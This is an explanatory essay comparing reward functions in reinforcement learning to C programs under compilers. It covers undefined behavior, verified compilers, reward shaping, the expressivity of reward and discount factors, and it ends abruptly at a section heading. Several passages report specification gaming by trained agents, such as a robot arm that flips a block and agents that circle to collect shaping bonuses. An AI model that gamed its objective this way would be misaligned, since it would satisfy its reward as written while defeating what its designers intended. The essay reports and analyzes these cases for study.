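# When the meaning of a reward function depends on the optimizer that consumes it

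## Reward functions, learning algorithms and the comparison with compilers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions to take. The designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step, and a learning algorithm changes the system's behavior to increase the total. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models.

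In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave the same reward function to two standard algorithms, DDQN and A2C, in a small grid world where an agent has to drink before it can eat. Out of a million time steps, the agent was fed for 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When the researchers ran each algorithm 30 more times, the gap was smaller but still statistically significant.

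Whether the reward function meant the same thing in both cases is less settled than it would be for a program. Programmers expect source code in a well-defined language to do the same thing under every correct compiler, and if it does not, either the code or the compiler has a fault that someone can find. One view is that a reward function means a ranking of policies (rules for choosing actions), so A2C failed to find a good one. Another is that it is an instruction to one particular learner, so a reward function that does not work with A2C is a bad instruction to A2C. A third is that its meaning is fixed only relative to a stated class of optimizers, where "optimizer" covers the whole procedure that turns a reward function into a policy: the algorithm, its settings, its starting point and its training budget.

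### The basic terms, in a corridor of four cells

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

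For example, suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor with cells 1, 2 and 3 and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent can step left or right, but a step left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. The run ends at the goal. The step that reaches the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; "always go right" is one. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward by the discount factor:

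G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a run straight to the goal takes three steps and has a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. A run with one step back takes five steps and has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The shorter route is better under this reward function only because of the discount factor, since the two runs would tie with γ = 1.

A Q-value is an estimate of the return that follows from taking a given action in a given state. If the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, the correct Q-value for "right" is 1 in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 2 and 0.81 in cell 1. For "left" in cell 2 it is 0.9 × 0.81, about 0.73, because the agent uses a step to move back to cell 1. An agent with these values would only need to pick the action with the larger value in each cell.

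If the reward function instead gives −1 for every step and no bonus for reaching the goal, the return of the direct run becomes −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. All the numbers are different, but the best policy is still "always go right".

### How the algorithms use the number

Q-learning keeps a table with one Q-value for each pair of state and action, often starting at zero. After each step from state s to state s′ it corrects one entry:

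Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the entry moves. The reward is one part of the target, and the rest comes from the learner's own table. Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent reaches the goal for the first time under the first reward function. The entry for "right" in cell 3 goes from 0 to 0.5. The next time the agent steps right out of cell 2, that entry goes from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, although the step earned no reward. The value of the goal spreads backwards through the table, roughly one cell per visit. DDQN is a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network.

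Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ (in practice, the weights of a neural network), the algorithm runs it for a while, and for each action that the agent took it makes a change of this form:

θ ← θ + α · Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely, and Gₜ is the return from that step onward. Reward here determines how strongly the update pushes in that direction. After a direct run down the corridor, the updates for the three steps to the right have weights of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A run that hits a time limit without reaching the goal has a return of zero and leaves the policy unchanged. With the step penalty, the updates push against every action taken, and the policy improves only because they push harder against actions that lead to long runs. Most implementations subtract a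 baseline, an estimate of the usual return from that state, so that updates favor better-than-usual actions and push against the others. A2C is a method of this type that learns its baseline alongside the policy.

These differences matter even for changes to the reward function that look harmless. If every reward is doubled, a Q-learner whose table starts at zero ends up with every entry doubled. The largest entry in each state is still the largest, so the learner behaves exactly as before. For a plain policy-gradient learner, the same change doubles every update, which is equivalent to doubling the learning rate and can make training unstable. In a task where every run has the same length, adding 10 to the reward for each step leaves the best policies unchanged. The policy-gradient updates keep their average direction but become much noisier. In the Q-learner's table, whichever action the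 agent tries first gets a much higher value than the untried ones, so the agent will tend to repeat it.

A step penalty does the reverse. Each action the agent tries drops in value below the untried actions, which are still at zero, so the agent explores systematically. With a reward only at the goal, all the values in the table stay at zero and the agent wanders at random until it happens to reach the goal. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) cites a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons, which showed that the time Q-learning needs can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward, while a number of steps proportional to |A| × |S|² is enough under the step penalty. Sowerby and colleagues found the same advantage for the penalty in a corridor of 60 states. Both reward functions have the same best policy, so the difference must come from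 how the agent behaves while learning it.

### How a language standard separates meaning from compilation

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a particular machine, and an optimizing compiler also rewrites the code to make it faster. Compilers do this in very different ways, so a program can have a single meaning only if something other than a compiler defines it.

The C standard, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024), specifies how to interpret a C program but not how to transform it for a machine. It does this by describing an imaginary computer. In the 1999 edition, clause 5.1.2.3, *Program execution*, defines the meaning of a program as the behavior of "an abstract machine in which issues of optimization are irrelevant", and then lists the minimum requirements for a real implementation. When the program ends, its files must hold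 what the abstract machine would have written. Input and output on interactive devices must happen as specified. Accesses to variables marked "volatile" (typically memory that something outside the program can also read or change) must be complete at certain defined points.

Everything else is up to the compiler. Programmers call this the "as-if" rule. *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, Svoboda's draft for the C committee's study group on the subject, states that the program must behave, but need not operate, as if the machine were executing the written code. A compiler may reorder two assignments, drop a calculation whose result nobody uses, or merge two loops, as long as the observable behavior stays the same.

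An example from the 1999 text shows how the legality of an optimization can depend on what counts as "observable". Take the sum a + 32760 + b + 5 on a machine whose integers run from −32768 to 32767, with a = −32754 and b = −15. Adding from left to right gives 6, −9 and −4, all within range. If a compiler combined the constants and computed (a + b) + 32765 instead, a + b would be −32769, which is out of range. On a machine that halts on out-of-range results, the rewritten program would halt and the original would not, so the compiler may not make the change. The change is legal if such results wrap around to the other end of the range, because the final answer is still −4.

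The standard also leaves some behavior open, in three categories that people often confuse. Behavior is implementation-defined when each compiler must pick an option, document it and stick to it, as with the size of the basic integer type. Behavior is unspecified when the standard allows two or more options and the compiler need not document its choice. The order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments is an example. Undefined behavior covers errors and nonportable constructs for which the standard "imposes no requirements", such as writing past the end of an array, or signed integer overflow, where a calculation on integers that can be positive or negative gives a result too large for its type.

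Undefined behavior is mostly deliberate. Svoboda gives the example of writing to element x of a five-element array. To guarantee any particular result when x is 42, the compiler would have to add a range check to every such write and keep track of the size of every array, which would make programs slower than the designers of C wanted. So under the standard, the programmer in effect promises that x will be in range. In return, the standard defines full portability. Clause *4. Conformance* says that a strictly conforming program is one whose output does not depend on any unspecified, undefined or implementation-defined behavior. Many useful programs do not meet this definition, but it makes clear what full portability would require.

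### A test that the compiler may delete

Here is a complete C function. It returns 1 if x + 1 is greater than x, and 0 otherwise.

```c
int bigger(int x) {
    return x + 1 > x;
}
```

On most current machines, the largest value of x is 2,147,483,647. For every smaller value, x + 1 > x is true and the function returns 1. For the largest value, the addition overflows and the C standard imposes no requirement, so 1 is acceptable there too. A compiler may therefore replace the whole function with "return 1". Chris Lattner, the architect of the Clang compiler, uses this comparison as an example in *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (LLVM Project Blog, 2011). He adds that Clang and GCC accept an option, -fwrapv, that makes overflow wrap around. With that option on, x + 1 is −2,147,483,648 for the largest x, so the function must return 0 for that value and the compiler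 can no longer replace it with "return 1". The option changes what the function means without changing its source text.

Being allowed to assume that overflow never happens matters a good deal in loops. If a loop counts i up from 0 for as long as i ≤ N, the compiler may conclude that it runs exactly N + 1 times, which makes a range of loop optimizations possible. If overflow wraps, the loop could run forever when N is the largest integer, and the compiler has to allow for that.

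Relying on the undefined case can make a program insecure. Lattner's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #2/3* (LLVM Project Blog, 2011) shows a function that stops the program if size > size + 1, in order to catch an overflow, and otherwise reserves size + 1 bytes of memory. The compiler may take this comparison, the reverse of the one above, to be always false and remove the check. An attacker who can supply a file of the right size may then be able to exploit the program. An auditor would still see the check in the source, and ordinary tests would pass because almost no test uses the one value that overflows. Comparing size directly with the largest integer fixes the problem, because it involves no overflow.

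Even the order of two optimizations can change what a compiled program does. Lattner's example is a function that reads through a pointer into a variable it never uses, then returns early if the pointer is null (points to nothing), and otherwise writes through the pointer. One optimization removes reads whose result is never used. Another removes null checks on a pointer that the program has already read through, since reading through a null pointer is undefined. If the first runs before the second, the read is removed and the check stays. In the opposite order, the check is removed because of the read, and then the read is removed too, but both results are correct translations of the function.

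A program can therefore run for years and then break under a better compiler. In *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013) tested which versions of well-known compilers delete six sanity checks of this type. GCC's 2001 version deleted one of the six, the 2006 version two, the 2007 version three and the 2013 version five. One of the checks tests whether x + 100 is negative when x is already known to be positive, which can only happen after an overflow. The first three versions kept this check, but the 2013 version deleted it because GCC had become better at working out the range of values a variable can take. Turning optimization down does not reliably prevent such deletions, since some compilers make them even at their lowest setting.

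Wang and colleagues estimated that code of this type exists in 40% of the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ in a release of the Debian operating system, and developers confirmed and fixed 160 bugs found with their detection tool. They define the problem by comparing C, the language as the standard defines it, with C*, a dialect in which the undefined cases have the results that programmers tend to expect, such as overflow that wraps around. Code is "unstable" if some replacement for it is legal under C but not under C*. Unstable code is therefore code written with C* in mind but compiled as C.

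People still disagree about who is to blame. Svoboda calls it a misconception that optimization breaks code, and says it mostly exposes existing bugs. Victor Yodaiken, a systems programmer, argues in *undefined behavior and the purpose of c* (2018) that compiler developers have read too much into the standard. In his view, "no requirements" does not entitle a compiler to assume that overflow never happens and delete the programmer's test for it, while generating code that does overflow. Wang and colleagues have some sympathy for both sides, and conclude that language designers should use undefined behavior sparingly. It seems significant that the two sides disagree about what a few sentences in a text permit, and that a committee can change those sentences.

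### What a verified compiler proves

Compilers have bugs, and a standard is no help against them. The manual of CompCert, a C compiler for safety-critical software, quotes a team that spent two and a half years testing compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. CompCert is the best-known attempt to rule out such bugs by mathematical proof.

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, sets out what there is to prove. Write S ⇓ B for "program S can execute with observable behavior B", where a behavior includes the trace of input and output and whether the program ends, runs forever or "goes wrong" by invoking an undefined operation. The obvious requirement on a source program S and its compiled version C is that they have exactly the same behaviors:

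for all B: S ⇓ B if and only if C ⇓ B

Leroy rejects this as too strong. Where the language allows several orders of evaluation, the compiler picks one, so C has fewer behaviors than S. And if the compiler removes an unused division by zero, S goes wrong and C does not, which nobody would complain about. He therefore relaxes the requirement:

if S cannot go wrong, then for all B: C ⇓ B implies C's behavior B is one that S allows (S ⇓ B)

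If the source program has no undefined operations, the compiled program can do only what the source permits. So any proof that the source meets a specification of its observable behavior also holds for the compiled code.

A verified compiler comes with a computer-checked proof that this relation holds whenever the compiler produces code. It may instead report an error and produce nothing. Leroy points out that a compiler that always fails would count as verified, though useless, but a verified compiler must never silently produce wrong code. The proof for CompCert consists of a separate proof for each of its 15 compilation passes. These combine into a proof for the whole compiler because each intermediate language between C and machine code has its own formal definition. CompCert's definition of its source language settles some questions that the C standard leaves open, including the result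 of signed overflow, so the function `bigger` has one correct answer for every x.

The guarantee does not cover execution time or memory use, which do not count as observable, and about 10% of the compiler's algorithms remain outside the proof. The generated code also runs roughly 10% slower than GCC's at its first level of optimization. Still, the random testers spent about six CPU-years on a 2011 version without finding a case of wrong code. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that the compiler had been qualified for avionics software on the ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

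### The correspondence, and where it fails

| Programming | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Source program | Reward function, together with the environment it refers to |
| Compiler and its settings | Optimizer |
| Compiled binary | Trained policy |
| Abstract machine of the standard | Solution concept: a statement of what counts as the correct answer to a reward function |
| Observable behavior | What the policy does in the environment |
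| Undefined behavior | Whatever the solution concept leaves open |

Others have drawn parts of this comparison before. Sowerby and colleagues list "Machine Learning as Programming" among their paper's keywords. In *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani propose a language for describing a robot's task and an algorithm that compiles the description into a reward function, then uses standard reinforcement learning to get a control policy. They explicitly compare this process to a compiler generating machine code. In their scheme, though, the task description is the source program and the reward function is an intermediate language. This makes the question about meaning more pressing, if anything. Leroy can chain his proofs only because every intermediate language has a formal definition, and a chain from task to reward function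 to policy would need one for reward functions.

Some reward functions are literally programs. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021) presents a method in which the designer writes a reward program with gaps, and an algorithm fills them from expert demonstrations. More recent systems have language models write the code. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes several, including Eureka, which revises its reward programs based on training results. Such code has a clear meaning as code, since any correct implementation of the programming language will compute the same number for each step. The survey warns that a reward program can be precise in this sense and still fail to match the behavior its designer wanted. Agreement about the numbers also doesn't settle which policy training should produce, and this is the sense of "meaning" at issue between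 DDQN and A2C.

The comparison fails in several places, most obviously because compilers preserve meaning exactly and learners approximate it. Leroy's theorem does not allow for a nearly correct binary, whereas a policy that collects 95% of the possible return is often a success. A compiler that runs out of resources reports an error, but a learner that runs out of training time normally returns its current policy with no indication of how far it got. For unproved compilers, Leroy describes a fallback in which a separate program checks each compiled output against its source and rejects whatever it cannot confirm. A similar check is possible for a small grid world, where exact methods can compute the best policy for comparison, but no such reference answer is available for a walking robot or a language model.

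A deeper difference is that a C program prescribes what happens for each input, whereas a reward function only scores what the agent does. The scores do not pick out any behavior without a further rule, such as "maximize the expected return". In this respect, a reward function is more like a problem that an engineer gives to a numerical solver than like a program. The comparison with compilers can still hold, since such problems can have well-defined solutions that a solver fails to find, but the rule has to come from outside the reward function.

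The boundary between source and optimizer is also less clear in reinforcement learning than with compilers, where programmers agree that a flag such as -fwrapv is not part of the program. Formally, the discount factor belongs to the MDP, and Sowerby and colleagues treat it as part of the environment. Booth and colleagues note that practitioners typically choose it to suit the algorithm, and that it could equally well count as one of the algorithm's settings. In the corridor, the discount factor determines whether a detour reduces the return.

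No standard specifies the minimum that an optimizer must guarantee to the person who wrote a reward function. Strictly speaking, there is therefore no undefined behavior either, because undefined behavior is an exception to rules that otherwise apply. People can also assume different dialects, like the C and C* of Wang and colleagues, with nothing to correct them. Most of the experts whom Booth and colleagues observed chose rewards by asking how good each state was in itself, while the algorithms add rewards up over time. The nearest thing to a shared rule is the textbook convention that the correct solution for a reward function is a policy with the highest expected return. By that convention, A2C's 107 fed time steps were a poor result, but the convention does not require any algorithm to do better within a given amount of training.

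## The view that a reward function means a ranking of policies

The textbook convention singles out the policy with the highest expected return. But for a given environment, distribution of starting states and discount factor, every policy has an expected return, so all the policies can be ranked, with ties. On the ranking view, the reward function means this ranking. An optimizer searches the ranking, and the closer it gets to the top, the better it is.

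The definition mentions no algorithm, so it can give a reward function a meaning that doesn't depend on the optimizer, just as the abstract machine gives a C program a meaning that doesn't depend on the compiler. It also handles approximate results, which fit poorly into the comparison with compilers, because a nearly optimal policy still has a definite place in the ranking. And it gives a rule for assigning blame. If the designer dislikes the top policy, the reward function is wrong. If the designer would have been happy with the top policy but training stopped far below it, the optimizer is at fault. On this account, DDQN and A2C had the same task, and A2C did it badly.

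Textbooks usually advise, in the same spirit, that the reward should specify what the designer wants, not how to get it. A chess program should earn reward for winning but not for taking pieces, because otherwise it may find a way to take pieces and still lose. Knowledge about how to play belongs in the starting policy or Q-values.

In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind essay, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) apply the blame rule to about 60 cases in which an agent satisfied its objective as written but not as intended. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. The essay attributes such behavior to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". It counts the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the specification.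 If that is right, a weaker algorithm that never discovered the flip and stacked the blocks would be no evidence that the reward function meant stacking, because the function still ranked flipping at least as high.

### Changes that leave the ranking alone

If reward functions have meanings, it should be possible to prove that some different-looking ones mean the same thing. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is an easy case, since it multiplies every policy's return by that number and leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding to the reward is a harder case. Designers often want to do this, a practice they call reward shaping, because a reward that comes only at the goal gives a learner little feedback to learn from.

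Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of addition that is always safe. Give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for each step from s to s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policies are the same with or without the addition, whatever the scores. They also proved that if an added term does not have this form, it makes a worse policy come out best for some combination of transition function and original reward.

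The first half has a short proof. Along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the added terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last remain. If the run goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount.

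The argument therefore preserves the whole order and not only its top. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for this reason. For the ranking view this matters more than the result about the best policies, since trained policies are seldom the best ones. (Shaping can still change how quickly a learner gets anywhere; for some learners it amounts to a change in their starting Q-values.)

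### A bonus that makes circling pay

Suppose a task has two states, A and B, and a goal. The agent starts in A, where its only move is to B. From B it can go back to A or on to the goal, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal has a return of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and moving between A and B forever has a return of 0.

The designer wants to encourage progress and adds a bonus of 1 for each entry to B. Finishing is now worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. An agent that loops collects the bonus on every second step, which comes to

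1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

so the best policy is never to finish.

If we replace the bonus with a potential of 1 for B and 0 for A and the goal, the step from A to B earns an extra 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and either step out of B subtracts 1. Looping is then worth 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and finishing is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 3.6. Both figures are the same as without shaping, because the starting state has a potential of 0. The bonus failed because it rewarded the agent for arriving at B without penalizing it for leaving.

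This mistake has occurred in real projects. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track made it optimal to go round in circles hitting the same blocks.

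The converse still allows other kinds of bonus to be harmless in a particular task. In the two-state task, a bonus of 0.5 for entering B makes looping worth 2.63 and finishing 4.1, so finishing is still the best policy. But if the goal were worth 2 instead of 4, finishing would be worth only 2.3 and looping would be better. This bonus is safe only in some tasks, just as the reordered sum in C was legal only on some machines. A potential is safe in both cases without the designer having to check. For a designer who knows the environment, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

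### The potential of the goal, and potentials that move

The proof assumes the run never ends. When a run ends at step T, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and the agent can affect it by influencing when and where the run ends. The standard remedy is to set Φ to zero at every terminal state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits Grześ (2017) with showing that a learner can otherwise converge to a different solution.

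Even a constant potential can reverse the ranking. If A, B and the goal all have potential −5, the added term for each step is 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5, which the agent receives only until the run ends. Looping is then worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, and finishing is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 3.6 = 4.55. If the goal's potential is zero instead, looping is still worth 5, but finishing is worth 8.6. Both are then exactly 5 above their original values, as the theorem requires.

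Designers may also want the potential to change during training, for instance as better estimates of how good each state is come in. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the added term is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the potential at step k. The agent's arrival in s′ and its departure from s′ one step later then use the same number, so the sum still collapses to −Φ₀(s₀). If the designer used the current potential for both halves of each term, arrival and departure would no longer cancel, and the remainder would depend on the states visited. The conditions on bounded potentials and terminal states still apply.

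Software can easily break the pairing, because many learners store old steps and train on them again later. As Bahrpeyma points out, a program that keeps the old departure value of a stored step but recomputes the arrival value with a newer potential loses the guarantee. Recomputing both is legitimate at any one moment, but the learner then faces a series of different problems. If the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee covers a larger process that includes the learner's internal state, and it does not automatically apply to the original task. This seems to me a real drawback for the ranking view, since its main attraction was a definition that leaves the learner out.

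### Tasks that no reward function can express

Even if every Markov reward function has a definite meaning, there can be tasks that none of them expresses. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who must convey a task to a learner through a Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current step. The task can take three forms: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of runs of a fixed length. For each form, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function works.

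One of their examples has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts exactly the two policies that choose different actions in the two states. If both policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, because each action is chosen there by one of the two policies. A policy that chooses the same action in both states is then optimal too, although Alice wanted to exclude it. Rewards also can't express "always move in the same direction" in a grid world where the state is only the agent's position. In another, less troubling example, Alice cares what the policy would do in a state that the agent never reaches, and no reward can distinguish policies that differ only there.

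Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found some sets that no reward function could express. The share of sets that a reward function could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

They also give an efficient algorithm for checking whether a suitable reward function exists. It computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, with later visits discounted, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then searches for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and every other policy a lower one. If there are none, it reports failure.

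Some tasks can be expressed in two environments only by using a different reward function in each. Alice therefore has to know which environment Bob will act in, which is a good reason to count the environment as part of the source program.

This is consistent with the ranking view, because a reward function that fails to capture Alice's task still ranks every policy. But it weakens the blame rule, which places the fault in the reward function even when Alice could not have written a better one.

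### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries over histories.

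Four of their conditions are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair of lotteries. Transitivity rules out cycles. Independence requires that a preference for A over B still hold when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

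Together these guarantee a utility u for whole histories, but the reward for a step might then depend on everything that came before it. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that for any step t and any two futures A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where t·A is step t followed by A. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the step and not on the futures. They proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ such that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every history h. The theorem also has a formalization in the proof checker Lean.

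The axioms help locate what goes wrong in the difficult cases. Alice's preferences in the two-state task violate the fifth axiom. She wants the actions in the two states to differ, so her preference in the second state reverses depending on the action taken in the first, which no common shrinking factor can produce. Her preference about the unreachable state violates an earlier assumption by Bowling and colleagues that policies producing the same histories are equally good.

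Constraints can break independence. For example, a delivery robot might have to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its average energy balance at zero or above. A plan with 3 deliveries and a balance of 0 beats a plan with 10 deliveries and a balance of −1, which violates the constraint. If each plan is mixed half and half with a day of charging, which has no deliveries and a balance of +1, the first averages 1.5 deliveries with a balance of 0.5, and the second averages 5 deliveries with a balance of 0. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the second is now preferred. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can also violate continuity.

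Risk aversion causes a different problem. In another of their examples, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the goal penalizes variance heavily enough, the best choice is the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. A policy that cannot remember the first reward cannot do this. Adding the first reward to the state solves the problem, and a similar enlargement of the state solves the one in Alice's two-state task.

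Completeness is perhaps the most contestable axiom for human purposes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis gives up goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. One alternative is to use several reward numbers at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies, including sets that a single number cannot. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra expressive power requires violating at least one axiom. A designer who wants a set of acceptable policies and has no use for a complete ranking may reasonably accept that.

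### Whether the discount factor belongs to the task

The ranking depends on the discount factor as well as the reward. In the two-state task with the faulty bonus of 1 for entering B, looping is worth 1 / (1 − γ²) and finishing is worth 1 + 4γ. Looping ranks higher at γ = 0.9 (5.26 against 4.6), but finishing ranks higher at γ = 0.8 (4.2 against 2.78). The order flips at about γ = 0.88, with no change to the reward function or the environment.

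Theoretical work mostly treats the discount factor γ as part of the task. Abel and colleagues treat it as part of the environment, and they show that reward functions cannot express some tasks even if the designer may also choose γ. In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the designer's preferences determine the discount, which may vary from step to step.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a reason to let the discount factor vary. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, worth 100, 0 and 50 from low to high, and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. Pitis assigns plausible utilities to several plans and shows that no fixed discount factor below 1 can reproduce them, because rewards that fit some of the plans put two others in the wrong order. He uses seven axioms to derive a discount factor that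 depends on state and action. He also proves that a fixed discount factor can still give the correct value for the optimal policy. A conventional reward function may therefore identify the best policy but rank worse ones incorrectly, and a learner that stops early is likely to end up with one of the worse ones.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, states that the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but that in practice researchers using neural networks often lower it to make training more stable, even when the objective has no discounting. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines the effect of lower discount factors when the task metric is the undiscounted total reward over a limited time. The best discount factor for learning depended on the task and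 could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In one task, where a shorter route carried a risk of hitting a harmful object, the policy that was optimal under discounting was not optimal for the task metric at any discount factor.

One way to save the ranking view is to use two discount factors. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a separate "evaluation discount factor" for the quantity the agent is supposed to estimate. The evaluation factor would be part of the task specification, and the training factor would be an optimizer setting, open to criticism if it leads to policies that rank badly under the evaluation factor.

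For tasks that never end, one can also argue for dropping γ from the definition. Suppose the designer scores a policy by its discounted return, averaged over the states it visits in the long run. Each reward is then counted once in full, once multiplied by γ, once by γ², and so on, which gives it a total weight of 1 / (1 − γ). Every policy's score is its average reward per step times this constant, so γ doesn't change the ranking, though it can still affect what a learning algorithm finds.

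The ranking view works with any of these choices, as long as the choice is stated. Without a discount factor, a reward function does not yet define a ranking. With the faulty bonus, an engineer who lowers γ from 0.9 to 0.85 to stabilize training also changes the best policy from circling to finishing.

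## The view that a reward function is an instruction to one particular learner

Other researchers treat both the discount factor γ and the reward function as settings of the learner. On this view, it is not odd if an engineer lowers γ and then has to adjust the rewards to get the intended behavior, since both are means of training a good agent.

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, distinguish two jobs that one reward function usually does at once. It states preferences used to evaluate what the agent does, and it supplies parameters that guide the agent's learning or planning. The ranking view is a theory of the first job, while the instruction view concerns the second. On the instruction view, a reward function is good if training with it produces a good agent, however little the function resembles what the designer cares about.

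### A definition that includes the learner

The formal version comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They were interested in animals, so evolution takes the place of the designer and the measure of success is a fitness function F, which gives a score to a whole lifetime of behavior. For a learner A, a set R(A) of reward functions that A can use, and a distribution P of environments, the best reward function is

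r*(A) = argmax over r in R(A) of E[F(h)], with M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here h is the history that results when learner A trains on reward function r in environment M. The method is to train A on each candidate reward function, score the resulting histories with F, and keep the candidate with the highest average score. Finding this function is called the "optimal reward problem".

Replacing the learner, A, can change which reward function is best under this definition, even if F and the environments stay the same. The textbook definition of the best policy has no term like A, which also includes the learner's settings. In a follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues stress that the discount factor belongs to the agent and plays no part in calculating fitness.

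If R(A) includes the designer's own measure, written as a reward function, the best reward function in R(A) does at least as well as that measure. The definition does not determine whether it ever does better.

### Rewarding an agent for not being thirsty

Singh and colleagues tested this in a walled grid of 6 × 6 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners vary between lifetimes. Eating relieves hunger for one step and adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. (Booth and colleagues used a version of this task to compare DDQN and A2C.)

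The learner was Q-learning with a table, and a lifetime lasted 75,000 steps. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst, and judged each one at the learning rate and exploration rate that suited it best. The winner was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the agent receives 0.04 more per step when it is not thirsty, although drinking does not count toward fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone also gave a hungry agent more for not being thirsty, and performance peaked when the difference was 0.04. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more often, but under them it did not eat enough.

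A reward function that gave a positive value for eating and zero for everything else did very poorly, even though it is perhaps the most natural translation of the fitness measure. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because, unlike a step penalty, it has no negative values to drive exploration.

### A planner that looks two steps ahead

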